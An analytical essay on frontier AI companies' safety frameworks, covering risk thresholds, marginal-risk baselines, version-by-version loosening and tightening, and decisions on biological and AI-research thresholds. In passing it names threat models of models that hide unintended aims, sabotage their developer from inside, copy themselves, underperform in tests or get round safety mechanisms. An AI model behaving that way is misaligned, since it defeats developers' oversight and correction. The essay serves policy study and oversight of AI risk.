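- Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI's account of how someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon has five steps.
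- No company published the probability or severity of the harms in its threat models.
- Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate.
- No company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk at a tolerable level. Google DeepMind came closest with 50%, because it gave reasons for matching certain levels of security to certain abilities. Six of the twelve scored 10% or less.

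OpenAI defines severe harm fairly precisely, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. A reader therefore can't derive the High threshold from the definition, or tell whether a model just below High would be safe enough by OpenAI's own standard.

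The frameworks are also vague about safeguards. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", but does not specify how small a risk must be. It describes safeguards it might use without committing to any particular ones. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the internal safety group, although the board can reverse them. Anthropic was no more exact in the 2025 version of its own framework, where it promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

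Stelling and colleagues based their scores on whether a company had written something down, and they acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds that are far too high. Their ranking also depends on which evidence is used. They put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of the companies' conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

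The best passages from all the frameworks would together score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance methods exist but most companies haven't adopted them, while good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, we can infer little about a company's motives from the lack of a tolerable risk level in its framework. The lack of an internal audit, on which seven of the twelve companies scored zero, is harder to excuse, because banks and airlines have known how to do audits for decades.

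### The marginal-risk baseline

A company estimates marginal risk as the difference between what an attacker could do with the model and what the same attacker could do without it. Koessler and colleagues add that this difference should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The baseline can be fixed, as in OpenAI's comparison with the tools available in 2021, or it can move with whatever is available today. A moving baseline may include rival companies' models and the company's own previous model.

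Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of a catastrophe was 0.2% in 2023, that every new model adds 0.3 percentage points, and that no company will release a model that adds more than 0.5. If each company compares its model with what was available the day before, every model passes, and after eight releases the risk is 2.6%, thirteen times the 2023 level. With a fixed 2023 baseline, the second model would fail because the total increase would be 0.6 points.

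The companies' own industry body calls this problem "risk creep". The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) sets out how its members dealt with it at the time:

- Anthropic measured a model's abilities against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones.
- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without comparable protection. It had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change.
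- Google could adjust its security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm.
- Microsoft counted openly downloadable models among the tools an attacker already has.
- Meta looked only for "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, could not already produce.

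In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic excluded rivals' models from the baseline for judging abilities, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make such a risk from its own models acceptable. Anthropic later allowed rivals' conduct to affect its safeguards, but it kept the fixed baseline for judging abilities.

The companies reply that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while careless ones continue. They argue that if an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, refusing to release another protects nobody and may reduce the careful company's influence over the technology. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a baseline from 2023 will become less realistic over time.

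The reply is convincing for a single release, provided the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected. But every company can use it, so it does not answer the objection about the total. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to stay more protective than the rival in question. This slows the decline in standards but still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's. The Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question.

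A company that wants to justify a release will find the marginal baseline convenient, because a competitive industry nearly always has a rival to point to, though the reasoning may still be sincere. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment is therefore valuable, since it would let outsiders check whether the rival's model was as dangerous as OpenAI said.

### Unreasonable confidence or a young science

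The Frontier Model Forum describes an orderly process for choosing thresholds. Analysts at companies start with a possible catastrophe and ask how a model might help cause it, or start with a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. They consult experts, forecast when models will gain certain abilities, and simulate attacks in tabletop exercises. A framework includes a risk if the model adds to it, the harm would be severe, there is a credible path to that harm, and the harm could happen too fast to stop or be impossible to undo.

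Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to the confidence this implies. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. They argue that a list of foreseeable dangers leaves out any that nobody foresaw. They say a company should also estimate the chance that it has missed a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests failed to detect one, and the risk that remains after its safeguards. They found no such estimates in the five frameworks they read, and no process for producing them.

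Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They point out that this is inconsistent with Anthropic's promise to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat model that carried substantial risk. Anthropic could have justified the omission by estimating that the risk from persuasion was very low, but not by saying that it didn't understand the risk.

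Cohere used similar reasoning to exclude models that act autonomously or copy themselves, saying that research on those risks was immature and often lacked clear threat models. The Forum's requirement of a credible path has some of the same effect, because a danger nobody has studied will not have one. The Forum can answer that a company trying to guard against everything imaginable would spend much of its effort on speculation.

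The Forum regards risk estimates for AI as too uncertain to rely on heavily, while Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates, even though these are mostly guesses, so that others can challenge them. Collman and colleagues have the better argument, because a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk, and keeping its guess private does not make the guess more accurate.

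Collman and colleagues are less persuasive about motive. They argue that the gaps are "not a coincidence", because an honest estimate of total risk would discourage investors and invite regulation. That gives companies a reason to avoid the estimate, but it doesn't show that they avoided it for that reason. They concede that they can only guess at the mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism behind the gaps. They also believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so almost any framework that permits further scaling would look overconfident to them.

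### What the wording says about motive

A vague threshold is weak evidence of bad faith. The company may have wanted flexibility, but it may also have had cautious lawyers or not known where to set the threshold. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks they read suit a company still learning how to manage risk better than outsiders who want to hold it to account. A company's private practice may also be stricter or looser than its published text. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

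Precise reasons don't prove good faith either, since OpenAI could have chosen levels that suited its plans and written the rationales afterwards.

The wording is better evidence of a company's motives where it goes against the company's interests. Examples include Anthropic's prediction that ASL-3 would soon be a burden and its footnote about rivals' models, which gave up an excuse it might later have wanted. But both were easy to write in 2023, when Anthropic had no model at ASL-3 and no release that depended on the excuse. How strong they are as evidence depends on whether Anthropic stood by them once doing so hurt its interests.

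## How thresholds and commitments changed from version to version

Anthropic kept its 2023 footnote about rivals for thirteen months. The second version of its policy, in October 2024, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a total of fifteen versions of their frameworks. Anthropic explains most of its changes in a changelog, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasons. Google DeepMind lists the dates of its four versions. In the table, a revision is a tightening if it requires the company to do more than before, and a loosening if it requires less. The last column shows the number of days from the revision to the next major release, or to a later decision on a threshold that the revision affected.

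| Version | Main changes | Stated reason | Direction | Days to next release or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, 19 Sep 2023 | First version | – | – | 167 (Claude 3) |
| RSP 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | New AI research threshold; self-copying no longer triggers ASL-3; longer gaps between tests; wider escape clause | More flexibility; frequent tests crowded out better ones | Mixed | 7 (upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
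| RSP 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Mostly tightened | 52 (ASL-3 activation) |
| RSP 2.2, 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Insider theft adds little to the relevant threats | Loosened | 8 (ASL-3 activation) |
| RSP 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | No pause commitment; strictest security now only a recommendation; new public reports | Collective action problem; ambiguous thresholds; political climate | Mostly loosened | 259 (AI research threshold met) |
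| RSP 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause stated | Readers found the wording unclear | Clarified | 222 (same) |
| RSP 3.2, 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic's trust can ask for outside reviews and approves the reviewers | None | Tightened | 195 (same) |
| RSP 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten | To fit the threat model better | Unclear | 168 (same) |
| RSP 3.4, 8 Jul 2026 | AI research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see full reports; redactions disclosed | Threshold hard to apply; secrecy in a growing company | Mixed | 125 (same) |
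| Preparedness Framework (Beta), 18 Dec 2023 | First version | – | – | 147 (GPT-4o) |
| Preparedness Framework 2, 15 Apr 2025 | Persuasion dropped; clause on rivals added; new research categories | Sharper focus and clearer requirements | Mixed | 1 (o3); 504 (first Critical rating) |
| Frontier Safety Framework 1.0, 17 May 2024 | First version | – | – | 208 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Frontier Safety Framework 2.0, 4 Feb 2025 | Deceptive alignment added | To detect and monitor it | Tightened | 1 (Gemini 2.0 Pro, experimental) |
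| Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 Sep 2025 | Manipulation threshold; reviews of large internal deployments | New research; risks from misaligned models | Tightened | 57 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 Apr 2026 | Lower warning levels; stronger security | To spot less extreme risks sooner | Tightened | Not established |

### Tightenings and smaller changes

Not counting the three first versions, five of the twelve revisions mostly tightened a framework and two mostly loosened one. This count makes the companies look better than they should, because it gives Anthropic's new rule on who approves reviewers the same weight as its decision to stop promising a pause.

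All three of Google DeepMind's revisions tightened its framework on balance. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025, the company added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend (Google DeepMind, 2025). That September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could use to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company had already been reviewing the safety case for a model above a threshold before launching it to the public, and it now extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

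In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower set of warning levels and raised its security standard for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to the second of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

These changes constrained Google DeepMind little at the time. A new threshold does not affect the next launch if no model is near it, and the manipulation threshold applies only to harm "at severe scale", which the framework does not quantify. But a company that wrote its framework purely to justify its plans would not have needed to add a threat that its main competitors had left out.

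Anthropic's second version is harder to classify. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

Anthropic's explanations for the changes are plausible, although changing a rule just after breaking it looks bad. Testing every three months left staff less time to improve the tests, and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin with confidence. Anthropic also volunteered both breaches, including a three-day delay that a company looking for an excuse could have kept quiet about.

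Anthropic also stopped treating self-copying as an automatic trigger for ASL-3. It said it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat, and had since concluded that a model at that level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would run further tests and speed up its preparations when a model reached a checkpoint for autonomous work. The change is consistent with Anthropic having honestly learned more about the threat, and it also removed one of the two ways a model could trigger an expensive upgrade.

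Version 2.1 also loosened the policy in a less obvious way. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before it built a model at the level below. It dropped that promise 52 days before it activated ASL-3, saying that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The added thresholds outweigh this loosening, but ASL-4 was still undefined when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

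### The insiders left out of ASL-3

The only change in version 2.2 narrowed the set of people from whom ASL-3 security had to protect Anthropic's model weights. Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3.

The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so the exclusion covered the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic still had to protect the weights from employees with neither kind of access, who would find theft hardest.

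Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security:

- For biological and similar weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets round a model's restrictions, was a likelier route to this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not change the risk much.
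- For automated AI research, it feared that a model would sabotage the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal it.

This argument starts from a threat model, as these frameworks are supposed to. The second reason is sound if Anthropic had the right threat in mind. The first has a gap, because even a few thieves could supply many users. One employee who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone an unguarded model, whereas a company can fix a jailbreak once it finds it. Anthropic compared how likely the two routes were but did not show that the less likely one was safe to ignore.

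The timing also counts against it. Anthropic had based its weapons threshold on novices since at least October 2024, so the first reason would have been just as good then, or when it issued version 2.1, six weeks before the change. The old wording was also about to become burdensome. Anthropic's own rules required it to meet the ASL-3 standard or find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of any model at least as capable.

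Of all the revisions in the table, this one best fits the justification hypothesis, though it affected only one part of one standard. Finding a requirement hard to meet and then deciding it is unnecessary is how rationalisation works. The change may also have been innocent. Staff study a standard most closely when it is about to apply, so they may only then have found that this part was hard to meet and asked whether it mattered. Anthropic also published the change and its reasons before relying on them.

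### OpenAI drops persuasion and adds a clause about rivals

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework, and a day later it released o3, then its most capable reasoning model. The new framework dropped persuasion and reduced the tracked categories of risk from four to three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI said it wanted "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It would handle them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models after release.

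According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI tracks a threat under the new framework only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and net new, and if its harm is either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion would have difficulty meeting these criteria because propaganda usually works slowly, people can sometimes correct its effects, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a model adds to it. thezvi objected to the criteria because they exclude any danger that nobody can yet specify or measure, however serious it is.

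Google DeepMind considered the same threat five months later and added it to its framework. That decision weakens the claim that persuasion could not be turned into a threshold, though it doesn't show which company was right. OpenAI's decision to drop the category also makes the timing test harder to apply. OpenAI no longer had to publish a persuasion rating, so outsiders can't tell how close o3 was to the old High threshold.

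OpenAI also added the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause's conditions, including a public announcement, make it narrower than Anthropic's clause from six months earlier. OpenAI can act only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, which requires a forecast about the rival's unreleased work.

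Other parts of the revision were stricter or clearer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI created research categories and was developing threat models for dangers it did not yet understand well, including models that copy themselves, deliberately underperform in tests or get round safety mechanisms. Experts disagreed about the changes, and some praised the clearer categories. The framework was then stable for sixteen months. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach.

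OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But when it gave a model its first Critical rating on 1 September, announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it used the April 2025 thresholds. If OpenAI loosened its rules whenever they were about to apply, it would have tried to finish the rewrite first.

### Two AI research thresholds become one

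Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it dramatically accelerated AI progress.

Anthropic put a number on the second. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run another factor of 3. Multiplying these gives the yearly growth in effective compute:

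4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic saw or projected two years' worth of growth, at 35-fold a year, in a single year. That is about 1,200-fold (35²), which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

At the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and write an "affirmative case" in which it identified the main risks from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. At AI R&D-5, it also needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop governments from stealing the weights.

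By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Fourteen days later it published version 3.0, which removed AI R&D-4 and kept one threshold, at roughly the level of the old AI R&D-5. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, points out that the new version also dropped the commitment to write an affirmative case.

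Anthropic seems to have avoided little work by removing this threshold, which makes this a weaker example than it first appears of a company dropping a threshold just before a model reaches it. Anthropic had already decided not to rely on its own uncertain judgement, and on 10 February it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered much of what an affirmative case would have contained. Version 3.0 also requires it to analyse the risk from misaligned models in regular public reports, whether or not any model has crossed a research threshold.

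Anthropic previously had to explain how it had made the risk acceptable. It now has to describe the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, without having to reach a particular conclusion. It also has to make its argument more often than before.

Anthropic reworded the surviving threshold twice in the next five months. Version 3.0 defined it as compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this might mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall pace of progress, which is harder to reach because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. In July it added that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. By then it was also comparing the pace with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI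 contributed much to research, instead of with the average for 2018 to 2024.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It could have waited, since it hadn't yet observed this in current models, and a sceptic who had followed these changes might have expected it never to admit reaching the threshold. The admission also brought fewer obligations than it would have under the old policy, because the surviving threshold no longer requires ASL-4 security.

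### From an escape clause to the end of the pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor" scales so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent and AI would help prevent it.

The 2024 version covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed a threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The clause did not require a bad actor or a defensive use for Anthropic's own model. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would be small in that situation, so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government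 to regulate. Because Anthropic had several rivals, it might have been able to invoke the clause much of the time.

The clause was in a footnote. In the main text of version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and promised to prepare its staff for a possible pause.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, so it no longer needed an exception. It now uses three columns to list capability thresholds, what it plans to do by itself, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter than Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic says it cannot follow them unconditionally on its own.

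For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic now recommends that the industry meet RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), which is meant to stop governments from stealing model weights. The old policy called roughly this standard ASL-4 security. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold, by contrast, is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse central records of its AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. For help with known biological weapons, its plan is closer to its recommendation, because it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do.

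Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy, along with cyber operations, which it had listed as an ability that needed continuing assessment. Cyber operations had never had a formal threshold, so Anthropic gave up only a promise to consult experts, run tests and record important results. It published no reason. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic", which covers only threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. But OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for cyber abilities only six months later, so the removal looks poorly timed in hindsight.

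In exchange, Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and its most dangerous internal ones. It also has to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade itself on them. If it goes ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are already dangerous, the risk report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors. Under the old clause, it only had to acknowledge the risk and lobby for regulation.

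### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies these changes by arguing that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one developer stops to build safeguards while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic concludes that a unilateral pause could leave the world less safe, so a company should not promise one.

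In its announcement, Anthropic also made three observations from experience. First, its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer studies finished only after a stronger model had appeared. Second, political opinion in the US had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND considers its top level of security "currently not possible".

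Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that it had rejected this because it would undermine the intent of the policy. This counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted to justify its existing practices would probably have kept the impressive tiers and quietly filled them with measures it was already taking.

Anthropic could mostly have made this argument in 2023, when its rivals already existed. The new information since then was that governments had not stepped in, although Anthropic had originally hoped they would by the time the higher thresholds came near. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

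The argument's weakest premise is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. If Anthropic's presence mainly makes the race faster, the world would lose little if the company fell behind, and a pause would still be worth promising. Anthropic does not defend the premise in the policy, because it is the company's founding strategy. As the mixed hypothesis predicts, the threat analysis determines what Anthropic does about classifiers, reports and security research, but the plan to stay at the frontier limits what that analysis may recommend.

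Anthropic kept two conditions under which it would delay a highly capable model. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every relevant competitor could make such an argument, it would delay until its safeguards were as good as theirs. Neither condition is likely to hold while several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

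### Why two critics came round

Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". They worried most about the pause commitment. In their view, breaking such a promise attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while keeping it sends a believable signal that the danger is serious. A company that reports that the risk is too high but defends releasing the model anyway would neither attract that scrutiny nor send that signal. They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

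They became more favourable after studying the details. The old commitment had been weaker than it looked, because the escape clause made all of it conditional, and they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They then compared three things Anthropic could have done:

1. It could have kept the promise and actually paused, which in its own view would have cost it the ability to do safety research.
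2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency.

They preferred the third. They valued the risk reports, especially for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that it had not lowered any existing safeguard.

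They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. They thought it could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum spending on safety goals, and that it should be pushing harder for regulation if the problem is one of collective action. They also reported that some people had lost trust in the company because it had let the public believe the pause commitment was binding.

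If Anthropic was never likely to pause, as their defence holds, then the most prominent promise in its policy from 2023 to 2026 guided very little, whatever the rest of the policy achieved. Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's own argument that attaching burdensome requirements to thresholds had given it an incentive not to declare them reached. This is close to an admission that Anthropic was at least under the pressure that the justification hypothesis describes. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has explained the reasoning at greater length.

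### What the timing shows

Anthropic excluded more insiders eight days before ASL-3 took effect, OpenAI dropped persuasion the day before it released o3, and Anthropic abolished AI R&D-4 two weeks after struggling to rule it out. The timing of these changes looks less damning when the other revisions are counted. Of the nine versions in the table that date from before 2026, four came out within two weeks of a major release or the ASL-3 activation. One of the four loosened the framework, two were mixed, and Google DeepMind's February 2025 version tightened it.

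Leading developers release models so often that some framework revisions will fall shortly before a release by chance. If a company released a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random date would have a 23% chance (14/60) of falling in the two weeks before a release. On average, about two out of nine revisions would do so, and the chance of four or more would be about one in seven. This calculation assumes that the dates are independent, but a company may well publish a new framework and a new model together so that the model's safety report can use the new terms.

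The insider change and version 3.0 are still evidence for justification. The invented figures used earlier put the probability of a well-timed loosening at 0.6 under justification, 0.5 under the mixed hypothesis and 0.4 under guidance. With those figures, two independent loosenings would move an observer who started with the three hypotheses equally likely to 47% for justification, 32% for the mixed hypothesis and 21% for guidance. The several loosenings in version 3.0 count only once here, because the same people made them at the same time for the same reasons.

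The test also misses a company that plans ahead. Anthropic said it was restructuring its policy before it reached the higher levels. In February 2026 it moved SL4 into the column of recommendations, less than nine months before the rule would have applied. The rule looked distant at the time, and loosening a distant rule is normally weak evidence of anything. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the research threshold, its old policy would have required security against theft by governments before it trained or deployed any model at that level.

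## What companies did when biological and AI research thresholds came near

A threshold matters most when a model comes close to it and someone has to make a decision about that model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detail about such decisions. In the cases below, the company made the final decision itself, usually after outside experts had done some of the testing. Neither company reported delaying a release. The last two rows concern CB-2, Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

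| Model | Threshold | Evidence | Ruling | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Weapons help for people with basic training (ASL-3) | Mixed; main trial just inside the acceptable limit | Could not rule it out | Added classifiers and over 100 security controls |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Help for novices with known threats (High) | Small gains over models already close | Treated as High | Monitored all traffic; banned suspicious users |
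| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automating an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) | Benchmarks near their limits; survey of 16 staff | Not crossed | Wrote a sabotage report anyway |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Less clear than for earlier models | Not crossed | Blocked almost all biology questions in the public version |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not compared here | Not crossed | Kept separate public and restricted versions |

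### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the weapons threshold.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic chose the stricter safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would score. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, the company decided to use the stricter safeguards for its next flagship model whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted them ready early and expected to have to fix the first version.

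The most informative test of Opus 4 was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for the internet group, 42% for people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for people using Opus 4, 2.53 times the internet group's score.

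Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 passed by that standard, and everyone in the trial still made critical mistakes, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

The trial was too small to support a fine distinction. The averages for the internet group and the Opus 4 group each had a margin of 13 percentage points. Moving both by that much in opposite directions gives ratios from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12), a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. Once the internet group had averaged 25%, the trial could still help to rule the threshold out, but it could not show that Opus 4 had crossed it, because the upper limit of five times that average is 125%. Anthropic's alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means 80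 percentage points.

The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the threshold and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached it. Opus 4, allowed five attempts, scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic, and did slightly worse than its predecessor. A virology test with images was no longer useful because the predecessor had already beaten the experts on it.

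Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether these evaluations supported the decision. They support Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out Opus 4 significantly helping a novice, which was all its policy required. They don't show that the model could do so, and Anthropic did not claim that they did. An analyst who wanted to avoid ASL-3 could have cited the 2.53, the 17 out of 33 and the critical mistakes, and few outsiders could have proved the analyst wrong.

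Under the safeguards, classifiers checked every exchange with Opus 4 and blocked some of the content. They used extra computing power, which Anthropic called "moderate", and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them and staff would have more time to notice.

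But some of these measures were less of a sacrifice than they look. A company has commercial reasons to protect its most valuable asset from theft, so the security controls are weaker evidence than the classifiers that the framework guided decisions. The classifiers mostly just cost money and annoy customers, but they initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the old safeguards, and eight days before the launch it had narrowed the set of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. It also kept the right to remove the new protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

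### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, released on 17 July 2025, was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had already judged its earlier models to be close to the High threshold. Each improvement since then had looked minor, but OpenAI reasoned that enough minor improvements would eventually bring a model to that threshold.

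A comparison with only the last model would not have shown this, because a baseline that moves with each model hides gradual increases in risk. Anthropic had noticed the same problem while testing Opus 4 and called it a "frog-boiling effect".

OpenAI's test results were about as mixed as Anthropic's:

- On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the model did better than earlier ones but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
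- SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.
- Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

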